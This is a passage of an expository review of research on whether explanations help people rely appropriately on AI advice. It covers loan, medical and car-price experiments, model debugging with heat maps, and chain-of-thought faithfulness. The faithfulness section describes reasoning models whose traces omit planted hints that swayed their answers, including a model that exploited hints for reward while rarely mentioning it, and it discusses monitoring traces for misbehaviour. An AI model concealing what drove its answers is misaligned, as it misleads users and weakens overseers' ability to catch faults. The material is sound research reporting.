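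On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. On the other tasks, the AI's advice also helped, but explanations brought no significant further gain.

Explaining the AI's answer had no overall effect, but on the beer reviews and exam questions it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Some reviews began with praise and ended with criticism, and a participant who saw the praise highlighted could stop reading before reaching the criticism.

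Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could correctly classify the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes led them to rely on it less. More participants reported ignoring the AI in this task than in the others.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to accept uncertain answers, but those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves, and final accuracy did not significantly improve.

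The explanations may have had little to add, because users could learn where to be careful from the confidence score without reading any highlights. For each type of review, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. The AI was therefore wrong on 28% of those reviews, compared with 4% of the others.

Participants nevertheless valued good explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw human-written highlights adapted to the AI's confidence rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The group that saw highlights was not significantly more accurate.

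### A readable model and its large mistakes

The program's highlights came from LIME, which only approximates a model, so a defender of explanations could blame the approximation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by testing models that people could read directly. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants saw a model's predictions and then made their own. In the house price task that Bansal and colleagues describe, people's estimates were off by $331,000 on average without the model and by $232,000 with it. The model alone was off by $200,000.

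The researchers varied whether participants could see how the model worked and how many features it used, but otherwise kept its behavior identical. Participants who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. When the model made a sizable mistake, participants who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it than those who couldn't.

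Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this was "seemingly due to information overload". On this account, a participant working through the model's calculation has less attention left for the house and may overlook an unusual feature that makes the prediction absurd.

This is a problem for Rudin's argument that readable models help people spot faults in high-stakes decisions. An engineer who spends an afternoon studying a loan model's curves may well find a fault, but a loan officer with 40 applications to review is less likely to. A loan officer who used the model every day might stop finding it overwhelming, though, and experiments with newcomers can't rule that out.

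### Why an explanation cannot reveal an error by itself

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theoretical reason for such disappointing results. They define two functions. For any case X, f(X) is the true answer and g(X) is the model's answer. The model's error is then

z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 if f(X) = g(X)

Forward simulation tests how well a person can predict the model's answers. To accept right answers and reject wrong ones, they need to know whether each answer is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the true answer, so spotting every error is as hard as solving the task.

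Most explanation methods use only the model and the input. They can teach a person about the model, but that alone doesn't show where the model is wrong. To find errors from an explanation, the person also needs some knowledge that connects what they see to the true answer, which Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuition. They prove that without assumptions about this intuition, explanations may improve people's understanding of the model but not their ability to recognise its errors, and that a person working with the model cannot outperform both the person alone and the model alone.

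Suppose a loan officer sees that "feature B" lowered an applicant's score by 0.2. She has learned something about the model, but she can't tell whether B should count against anyone. If she then learns that B means "applied by telephone", she may suspect a mistake, because she can now compare the same attribution with what she knows about lending.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled how much intuition participants could use. People agreed with the model more often when they could not use their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers describe these results as supporting evidence rather than a direct test of their theorems.

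The second result shows that intuition can also mislead. If a heat map highlights a cloudy area of the lung, a doctor may accept a high pneumonia score because she would have looked there too, even though the cloudiness may have another cause. An explanation that fits what she already believes makes the advice more convincing, whether or not the advice is right.

People can sometimes recognise likely errors without knowing much about the task. Bansal and colleagues' participants could have done so from the confidence scores, and the credit manager in the earlier example could do so from a table of error rates for different groups. Somebody has to compare the model's answers with the true ones to produce that table, or to learn how far to trust a confidence score. These cases are consistent with the theory, which concerns explanations that contain only information about the model. Organisations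 therefore have a reason to supply records of past errors as well.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Users who know enough to check an AI's answer may still not check it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions when they make the answer easy to verify. Chen and colleagues show that the user must supply some knowledge. Given Fok and Weld's argument, it may be worth looking for explanations that require very little of that knowledge or make it quick to apply.

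A maze, for example, may take several minutes to solve, but if the AI draws its route, anyone who knows that a route can't cross walls can check it by following the line. In experiments with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze. Participants seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so overreliance was partly a choice that better explanations could change.

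Bansal and colleagues' participants had less to gain from checking. They earned five cents for each correct label, and the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews. For someone who would otherwise have accepted the AI's answer, checking perfectly would have added an average of 0.8 cents per review, not counting a bonus for very high overall accuracy. The highlights also saved little effort, because participants still had to read the whole review to be sure that its sentiment didn't change partway through. Doctors have stronger reasons to check the AI's answers, but they also have less time.

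In many tasks, no explanation can make the answer easy to verify. A loan officer can't check today whether an applicant will default in three years. She can check that the income on the application matches the payslips, and an explanation may help by showing that income mattered most to the prediction. This check would expose an error in the data but not in what the model has learned. The maze experiments are therefore good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but weak evidence that they will do so in lending.

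### Deciding first, and weighing evidence

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them commit to a decision before they see the AI's advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) report in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* that such designs reduced overreliance.

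Asking people to make their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation may not work everywhere. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, mention one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation first. A person who has already settled on an answer may hold on to it as firmly when it is wrong as when it is right, so the best order could depend on whether she or the AI is more often right.

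Miller proposes a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system would give people evidence for and against the hypotheses they are considering, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask what in the radiograph supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, and then do the same for heart failure. She couldn't simply go along with a recommendation, because there wouldn't be one. She would also have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong if the system offered the hospital's metal tag as evidence of pneumonia.

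She would still need the knowledge to weigh the evidence, and it would take her longer. A faulty model could also mislead her by leaving out evidence, which is much harder to notice than a tag.

### Dashboards and chatbots

A comparison by He and colleagues included an approach inspired by Miller's proposal. For each of ten loan applications, 306 participants decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, saw the advice of a model that was 70% accurate, and then decided again. One group saw only the advice. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the application and rerunning the model.

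The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation from a chatbot. The basic version guided users through menus. Participants in every group named the three features that had most influenced their decision, and the evaluative version encouraged its users to compare these with the features the model used. The third version used GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, to answer typed questions.

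| Interface | Switching rate | Resistance rate | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Basic chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Evaluative chatbot | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Every interface with explanations produced a significantly lower resistance rate than advice alone. In the direct comparisons, only the basic chatbot significantly raised the switching rate. Final accuracy did not differ significantly. As in the loan officer example, people gained when the model was right and lost when it was wrong, but here the two effects largely cancelled out.

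The chatbots did not clearly improve on the dashboard. Users of the basic chatbot switched to right advice somewhat more often than dashboard users and resisted wrong advice somewhat less often, but neither difference was significant. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot resisted wrong advice significantly less often than dashboard users, although they spent almost twice as long on the study.

He and colleagues expected the chatbots to help people understand the model better. They claim in the abstract that this happened, but their test found no significant difference in rated understanding between the dashboard and the two menu-based chatbots. For a more objective measure, they checked whether the three features participants named as most important matched the model's SHAP ranking. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot did significantly worse than users of the other interfaces. This test of understanding is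 questionable, though, because participants had named the features that influenced their own decision, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would get a low score.

The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people think they understand the model better than they do. People who felt they understood the model, or who trusted it more, tended to overrely on it more. A fluent chatbot could strengthen this feeling of understanding without making people better at judging the model's advice. Newer language models might explain a prediction more accurately than GPT-4, but they might also be more persuasive. Studies of language models' own answers raise the same concern.

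Every participant, including those who got no explanations, committed to a decision before seeing the advice, so committing first was not enough to prevent the fall in resistance. The evaluative chatbot didn't differ significantly from the basic one in trust or appropriate reliance. This is only weak evidence against Miller's view, because participants still saw the model's recommendation, which he wants to remove.

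The exact resistance rates are uncertain because the model was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, so each participant had few chances to resist wrong advice. But the fall appeared with all four interfaces, so it is unlikely to be due to one design.

### Studies of doctors and other clinicians

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. It also found three competing views of what appropriate reliance means, which makes results hard to compare. If Chen and colleagues are right that people need knowledge of the task to recognise errors, professionals should benefit more from explanations than novices do.

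Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI advice in medicine, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected performance, usually as the share of correct decisions. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six, and made it worse in two. One of the six studies that found no effect was a trial with a deliberately biased diagnostic model. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found that adding explanations to AI help did not significantly change people's performance.

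The medical studies also suggest that whether explanations help overall depends partly on how often the AI is wrong and whether its wrong answers come with convincing explanations. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. In three, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong. Two others found that clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which is the intended effect.

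Expertise had mixed effects. In one study, experts benefited from explanations of recommendations that the AI was unsure about, while non-experts did not, which fits the theory of Chen and colleagues. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Jackson and colleagues also report that experts tended to trust AI advice less than non-experts did. In two studies, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, which may partly reflect general caution rather than anything they learned from an explanation.

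A count of five, six and two gives a small study the same weight as a large one, though a small study can easily miss a real effect. Jackson and colleagues also counted anything meant to explain or clarify the AI's decisions as an explanation, so the 13 studies did not all test the same thing. Still, more than half found no improvement, so a hospital that adds explanations to a diagnostic system has no good reason to assume its doctors will make better decisions.

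Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. One followed how clinicians' use of AI advice changed over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. A doctor who works with a system for a year could learn when to resist its advice, but only if somebody tells her which of the patients she sent home with low scores later came back with pneumonia.

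## Explanations that language models write about their own answers

A language model writes its own explanations, whereas LIME and SHAP are programs separate from the model they explain, and an engineer can look up what they calculate. The language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer. The model can also explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

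Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether the lender's rules let her count an applicant's overtime pay as income, and mentions that her manager thinks they do. The model answers yes and adds that rule 14 allows it for anyone who has earned overtime for six months. This explanation can help her check whether the answer is right, but not learn why the model gave it. If the model would have answered no without the remark about her manager, the explanation is unfaithful, even if rule 14 does allow overtime to be counted.

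In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use the word "explanation" for supporting details of this kind, which give reasons why an answer is correct but not necessarily why the model produced it. Unlike a feature attribution, such details can be connected with the true answer if the officer opens the rulebook. Chen and colleagues showed that information about a model can't reveal its errors unless the user can make that connection.

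### Traces, summaries, justifications and sources

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer. The trace can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. People often read it as a record of how the model reached the answer, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, advise against reading it this way. They cite experiments showing that a model can reach a correct answer even when its trace means nothing to a reader.

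Many users never see the raw trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what appears to be a summary. A summary can omit the one sentence that mattered, such as a remark that the manager probably knows the rules.

A model can also be given an answer and told to argue for it afterwards. This justification cannot have influenced the answer, and it may even come from a different model. A reader can compare an answer with the links or documents it cites, but these sources don't show the model's reasons, and they can be wrong too. Kim and colleagues mention an evaluation of AI search engines that frequently found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

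### Planting a hint

Researchers can't read a model's reasons off its parameters, so they supply a reason themselves and check whether the trace mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
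3. Keep only the cases in which the model changes its answer to C.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 in which the trace mentions the hint. If the trace never mentions the professor, the reader gets only a chemical argument for C, an answer the model gave only after the prompt mentioned the professor.

Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports the main results in *Lie to Me*. Traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and traces from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length does not indicate completeness. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often for a higher score, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

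Models without special training in reasoning seem less likely to describe what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly higher for larger models.

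These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used two methods. The first searched each trace for phrases such as those about what a professor believes, and passed the traces without such phrases to a panel of three language models. The second had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the traces and count only those in which the answer depended on the hint. The table shows the rates for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

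| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone stole the answer key, and it gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A trace might mention that opinion, include a claim that the model will settle the question independently, and then end with the professor's answer. The phrase search would count that trace as faithful, which probably explains much of the gap. Whether it should count depends on the reader's purpose. An officer who sees her manager's opinion mentioned in a trace has enough reason to check the rulebook, but a researcher who wants to know how the model reached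 its answer still doesn't have an accurate account.

Results for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the judge applied a broader definition, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. So the higher figures from 2026 don't show that models have become more faithful. Comparisons within Young's study are safer because the questions, hints and judge were the same. In that study, the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1.

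Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the hint may be missing simply because a short answer leaves out most of what is in the trace.

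A hint test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary test questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Loire?" and "Is the Loire longer than the Rhine?" Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

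Unfaithful traces can still be useful to someone who reads many of them. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces may reveal misbehaviour well enough for monitoring even if they are not accurate records. An auditor who finds a stolen answer key mentioned in a trace has learned something important about the model. If the trace doesn't mention one, she has learned little, because models often leave such things out. But she can search thousands of traces and needs only some of them to mention the key, whereas the loan officer has one answer and at most one trace.

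### Explanations and sources for factual questions

A user who only wants to know whether an answer is right needs an explanation that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the explanation isn't faithful. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

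Every participant saw responses with an explanation, with three clickable sources, with both, and with neither. The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and how often they were right.

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
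|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers by 8.8 percentage points when it was right and by 6.7 when it was wrong, averaged over responses with and without sources. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points, which undid most of that reduction.

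The overall rates are a poor guide to everyday use because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A company that collected such ratings could not use them to tell which explanations had misled its customers.

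Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who didn't open one answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Part of this difference may be due to the kind of person who opens sources. Sources also made people more confident in their own answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

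Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, a share of about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of the others. The researchers hadn't varied the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

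Asking the model for more explanation may not help either. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for higher confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

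### Arguments on both sides

While Kim and colleagues asked questions whose answers people could look up, Palod and colleagues studied what explanations do when people can't check the answer. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each of five conditions and gave them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

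One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided justification, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided justifications and the arguments for and against. For the one-sided version, the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
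|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who guessed would have a rate of about 50%. The 47.3% in the first row mostly means that people who saw only the answers were close to guessing.

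In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and justifications "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The one-sided justification fits this description, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. But people who read the trace accepted 14.6 points more right answers than people who saw no text, and about the same share of wrong ones, so the description doesn't fit traces. Trace readers judged as accurately as people who read both sides. Palod and colleagues also claim that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest rate of false trust.

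People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, 46.9% of the time compared with 54.2% when they saw only the answer. But each figure comes from only about 100 judgments. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgments.

Some of the arguments against an answer also weren't specific. For a correct solution to an integral, DeepSeek-V3 listed mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to divide by two, without identifying any in the solution. Such a list gives readers a reason to be careful in general, but it doesn't help them find an error. The arguments might be more useful if the model had to point to the weakest step.

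Participants also indicated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces, even though the model that wrote the justifications was given only the question and the answer. As with heat maps, people's opinion of whether an explanation helped was a poor guide to whether it did. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't.

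### Justifications for the price of a car

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* estimates the effect of one-sided justifications more precisely, because 240 people each judged 16 used-car prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each price from photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers selected the cars so that its advice was right for 75% of them. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase, but did not clearly change how often people rejected wrong advice.

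People may therefore simply have agreed with the AI a little more often. As with the telephone applicants, this helps when the AI is usually right but can do harm in the cases a fault affects.

The researchers also showed people separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications next to the overall advice. People then followed right advice more often, but they rejected only 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% without the separate assessments. Decisions changed only when the two assessments agreed. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. The people who became more confident when ChatGPT repeated itself may have made a similar mistake.

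### Evidence next to the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to read than it was in the experiment with Theta. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong about half of them. On the same page, participants could click to open two documents that the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

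All participants saw the verdict and how certain the AI was. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of the certainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third group got no explanation.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
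| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. The experiment can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance, because everybody had it. Each group also had only 69 or 70 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the verdict explanation on the use of wrong verdicts runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 12, which includes the average 6.7-point increase that Kim and colleagues found. Participants could also easily avoid a wrong verdict by choosing "do more research", while Theta's users had to choose an answer.

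The more convincing result is that people read the evidence. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. The position of the documents probably helped, and so did the task, which was to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use. Someone asking a chatbot a question on the way to work has less reason to check the evidence.

Participants who saw an explanation were also less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57%) than participants who didn't (83%). Skipping documents saves time if the explanation describes them accurately, but only someone who opens them can notice when it doesn't. Some participants did report finding errors in the AI's logic this way. But participants couldn't see where the documents came from, and some treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

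### Which text to use, and who can check it

The loan officer who wants to know whether she can count overtime needs a link to rule 14 where she can see it before she decides. A justification helps her if it contains something she can look up. If she has no access to the rules, a justification will mostly make her more likely to agree with the model's answer. Showing her arguments on both sides may be better in that case, but the evidence for this comes from one small experiment.

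She can find out whether the remark about her manager affected the answer without a trace, by deleting the remark and asking again, preferably several times because a language model's answers can vary. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for predictive models. This test covers only the influence she thought of, so a developer who wants to discover unexpected influences has more use for a large collection of traces, along with tools that search for hidden behaviour.

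People who already know the subject may need no explanation. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without any accompanying text, and they were no more accurate with any of the texts. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they were right 46.7% of the time without a text, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with the trace, which was the best result for any of the texts. These subgroups are small.

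Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that people who doubt an answer may not check it, and may miss the error if they do. In the studies they review, general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, probably because they direct people to the answers most worth checking.

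A customer who asks the lender's chatbot about overtime usually has no such description and may not be able to see the rulebook either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The lender is in a similar position. It has the rulebook and can check the chatbot's answers to hundreds of questions before any customer relies on them.

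## Whether developers and auditors can find a fault in a model

Developers and auditors can study a model for days, run it on thousands of inputs and look through its training data, which a doctor or a loan officer can't do. If explanations help anyone find faults, they should help developers and auditors.

### Snow behind the wolves

An experiment in the paper that introduced LIME suggests that explanations help people find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

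The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

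| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. At the start, most of the students distrusted the classifier and nearly half suspected the snow, probably because both mistakes pointed to it. The researchers had also chosen a fault that anyone would recognise once LIME highlighted it.

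The same paper tested people on a fault that nobody had planted. The newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" correctly classified 94.0% of other newsgroup messages but only 57.3% of web pages about Christianity and atheism. After researchers removed many of the irrelevant words from its training data, the figures were 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers compared explanations of the two versions, and most correctly picked the second as the one that would do better in the real world, even though the first scored higher on newsgroup messages.

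Other workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. None of this required knowledge of machine learning. An auditor has a harder job because she usually has one model instead of two to compare, and she doesn't know whether it has a fault.

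### A tag that nobody had noticed

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unexpected fault that they had not planted. They compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a model using an older technique called Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a small tag named the source of the photograph.

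The researchers found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, while other pictures generally did not. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older model's confidence that it showed a horse fell sharply, while the network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

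The heat maps only gave the researchers a reason to look at the corner. They needed the photographs to find the pattern, and they needed the cutting and pasting to confirm that the model used it.

The same researchers at first missed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the borders of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. They looked through heat maps for all 20 types of object without noticing this. They found it later with a program that groups heat maps with similar patterns, which showed that the network had several very different ways of recognising aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

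These cases show that experts can find an unknown fault with the help of heat maps, but not how often they do, because an engineer who misses a fault usually has nothing to publish. The padding, for example, is known only because it was found with a second method.

### Bugs in the data, the model and the input

To measure how often people succeed, researchers need models whose faults they know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted bugs by where they arise:

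- Data bugs come from the training set. It may contain a spurious signal or wrong labels.
- Model bugs are defects in the parameters, for example when a programming error resets some of them to random values.
- Test-time bugs arise when the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from.

The researchers first checked by computer whether heat maps change when a model has a bug. To test a spurious signal, they trained a network on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. When shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, the network chose the animal that matched the background 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps from every method they tried emphasised the background.

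Heat maps were much less useful for the other bugs. When the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the heat maps for those pictures looked much the same as those from a correctly trained network. Some methods produced almost the same heat map even after the researchers reset the network's upper layers. An engineer using one of these methods could get a sensible-looking explanation from a broken network.

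The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the breed the model predicted and a heat map. They rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, reset parameters or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because of the predictions. When a model labels a pug a Great Pyrenees, people can see the mistake without a heat map. The researchers note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

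The model that had learned the backgrounds got a median rating of 2 with two of the heat map methods and 3 with the third, while a sound model got 4 with the first two and 3 with the third. Most participants said they rated the faulty model as they did because the heat map had not highlighted the part they expected. Two of the three methods apparently did help with this bug, although the abstract concludes that participants failed to identify defective models using heat maps. We can't be sure, because nobody rated the models from predictions alone. Some participants also recommended the faulty model despite what they saw.

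### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help an engineer who did not know what to look for. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, from which a model estimates a child's stage of development.

They planted each fault by altering the training images of a single class. In the hand images, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They then trained a model on the altered images in the usual way.

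To check that the model had learned the signal, they calculated a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the altered class, added the signal, and ran the model again. The score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to the altered class. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

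Three measures compare the explanations from these models:

1. The known-signal measure takes images that contain the signal and compares the faulty model's heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high value means that the heat map points to the fault.
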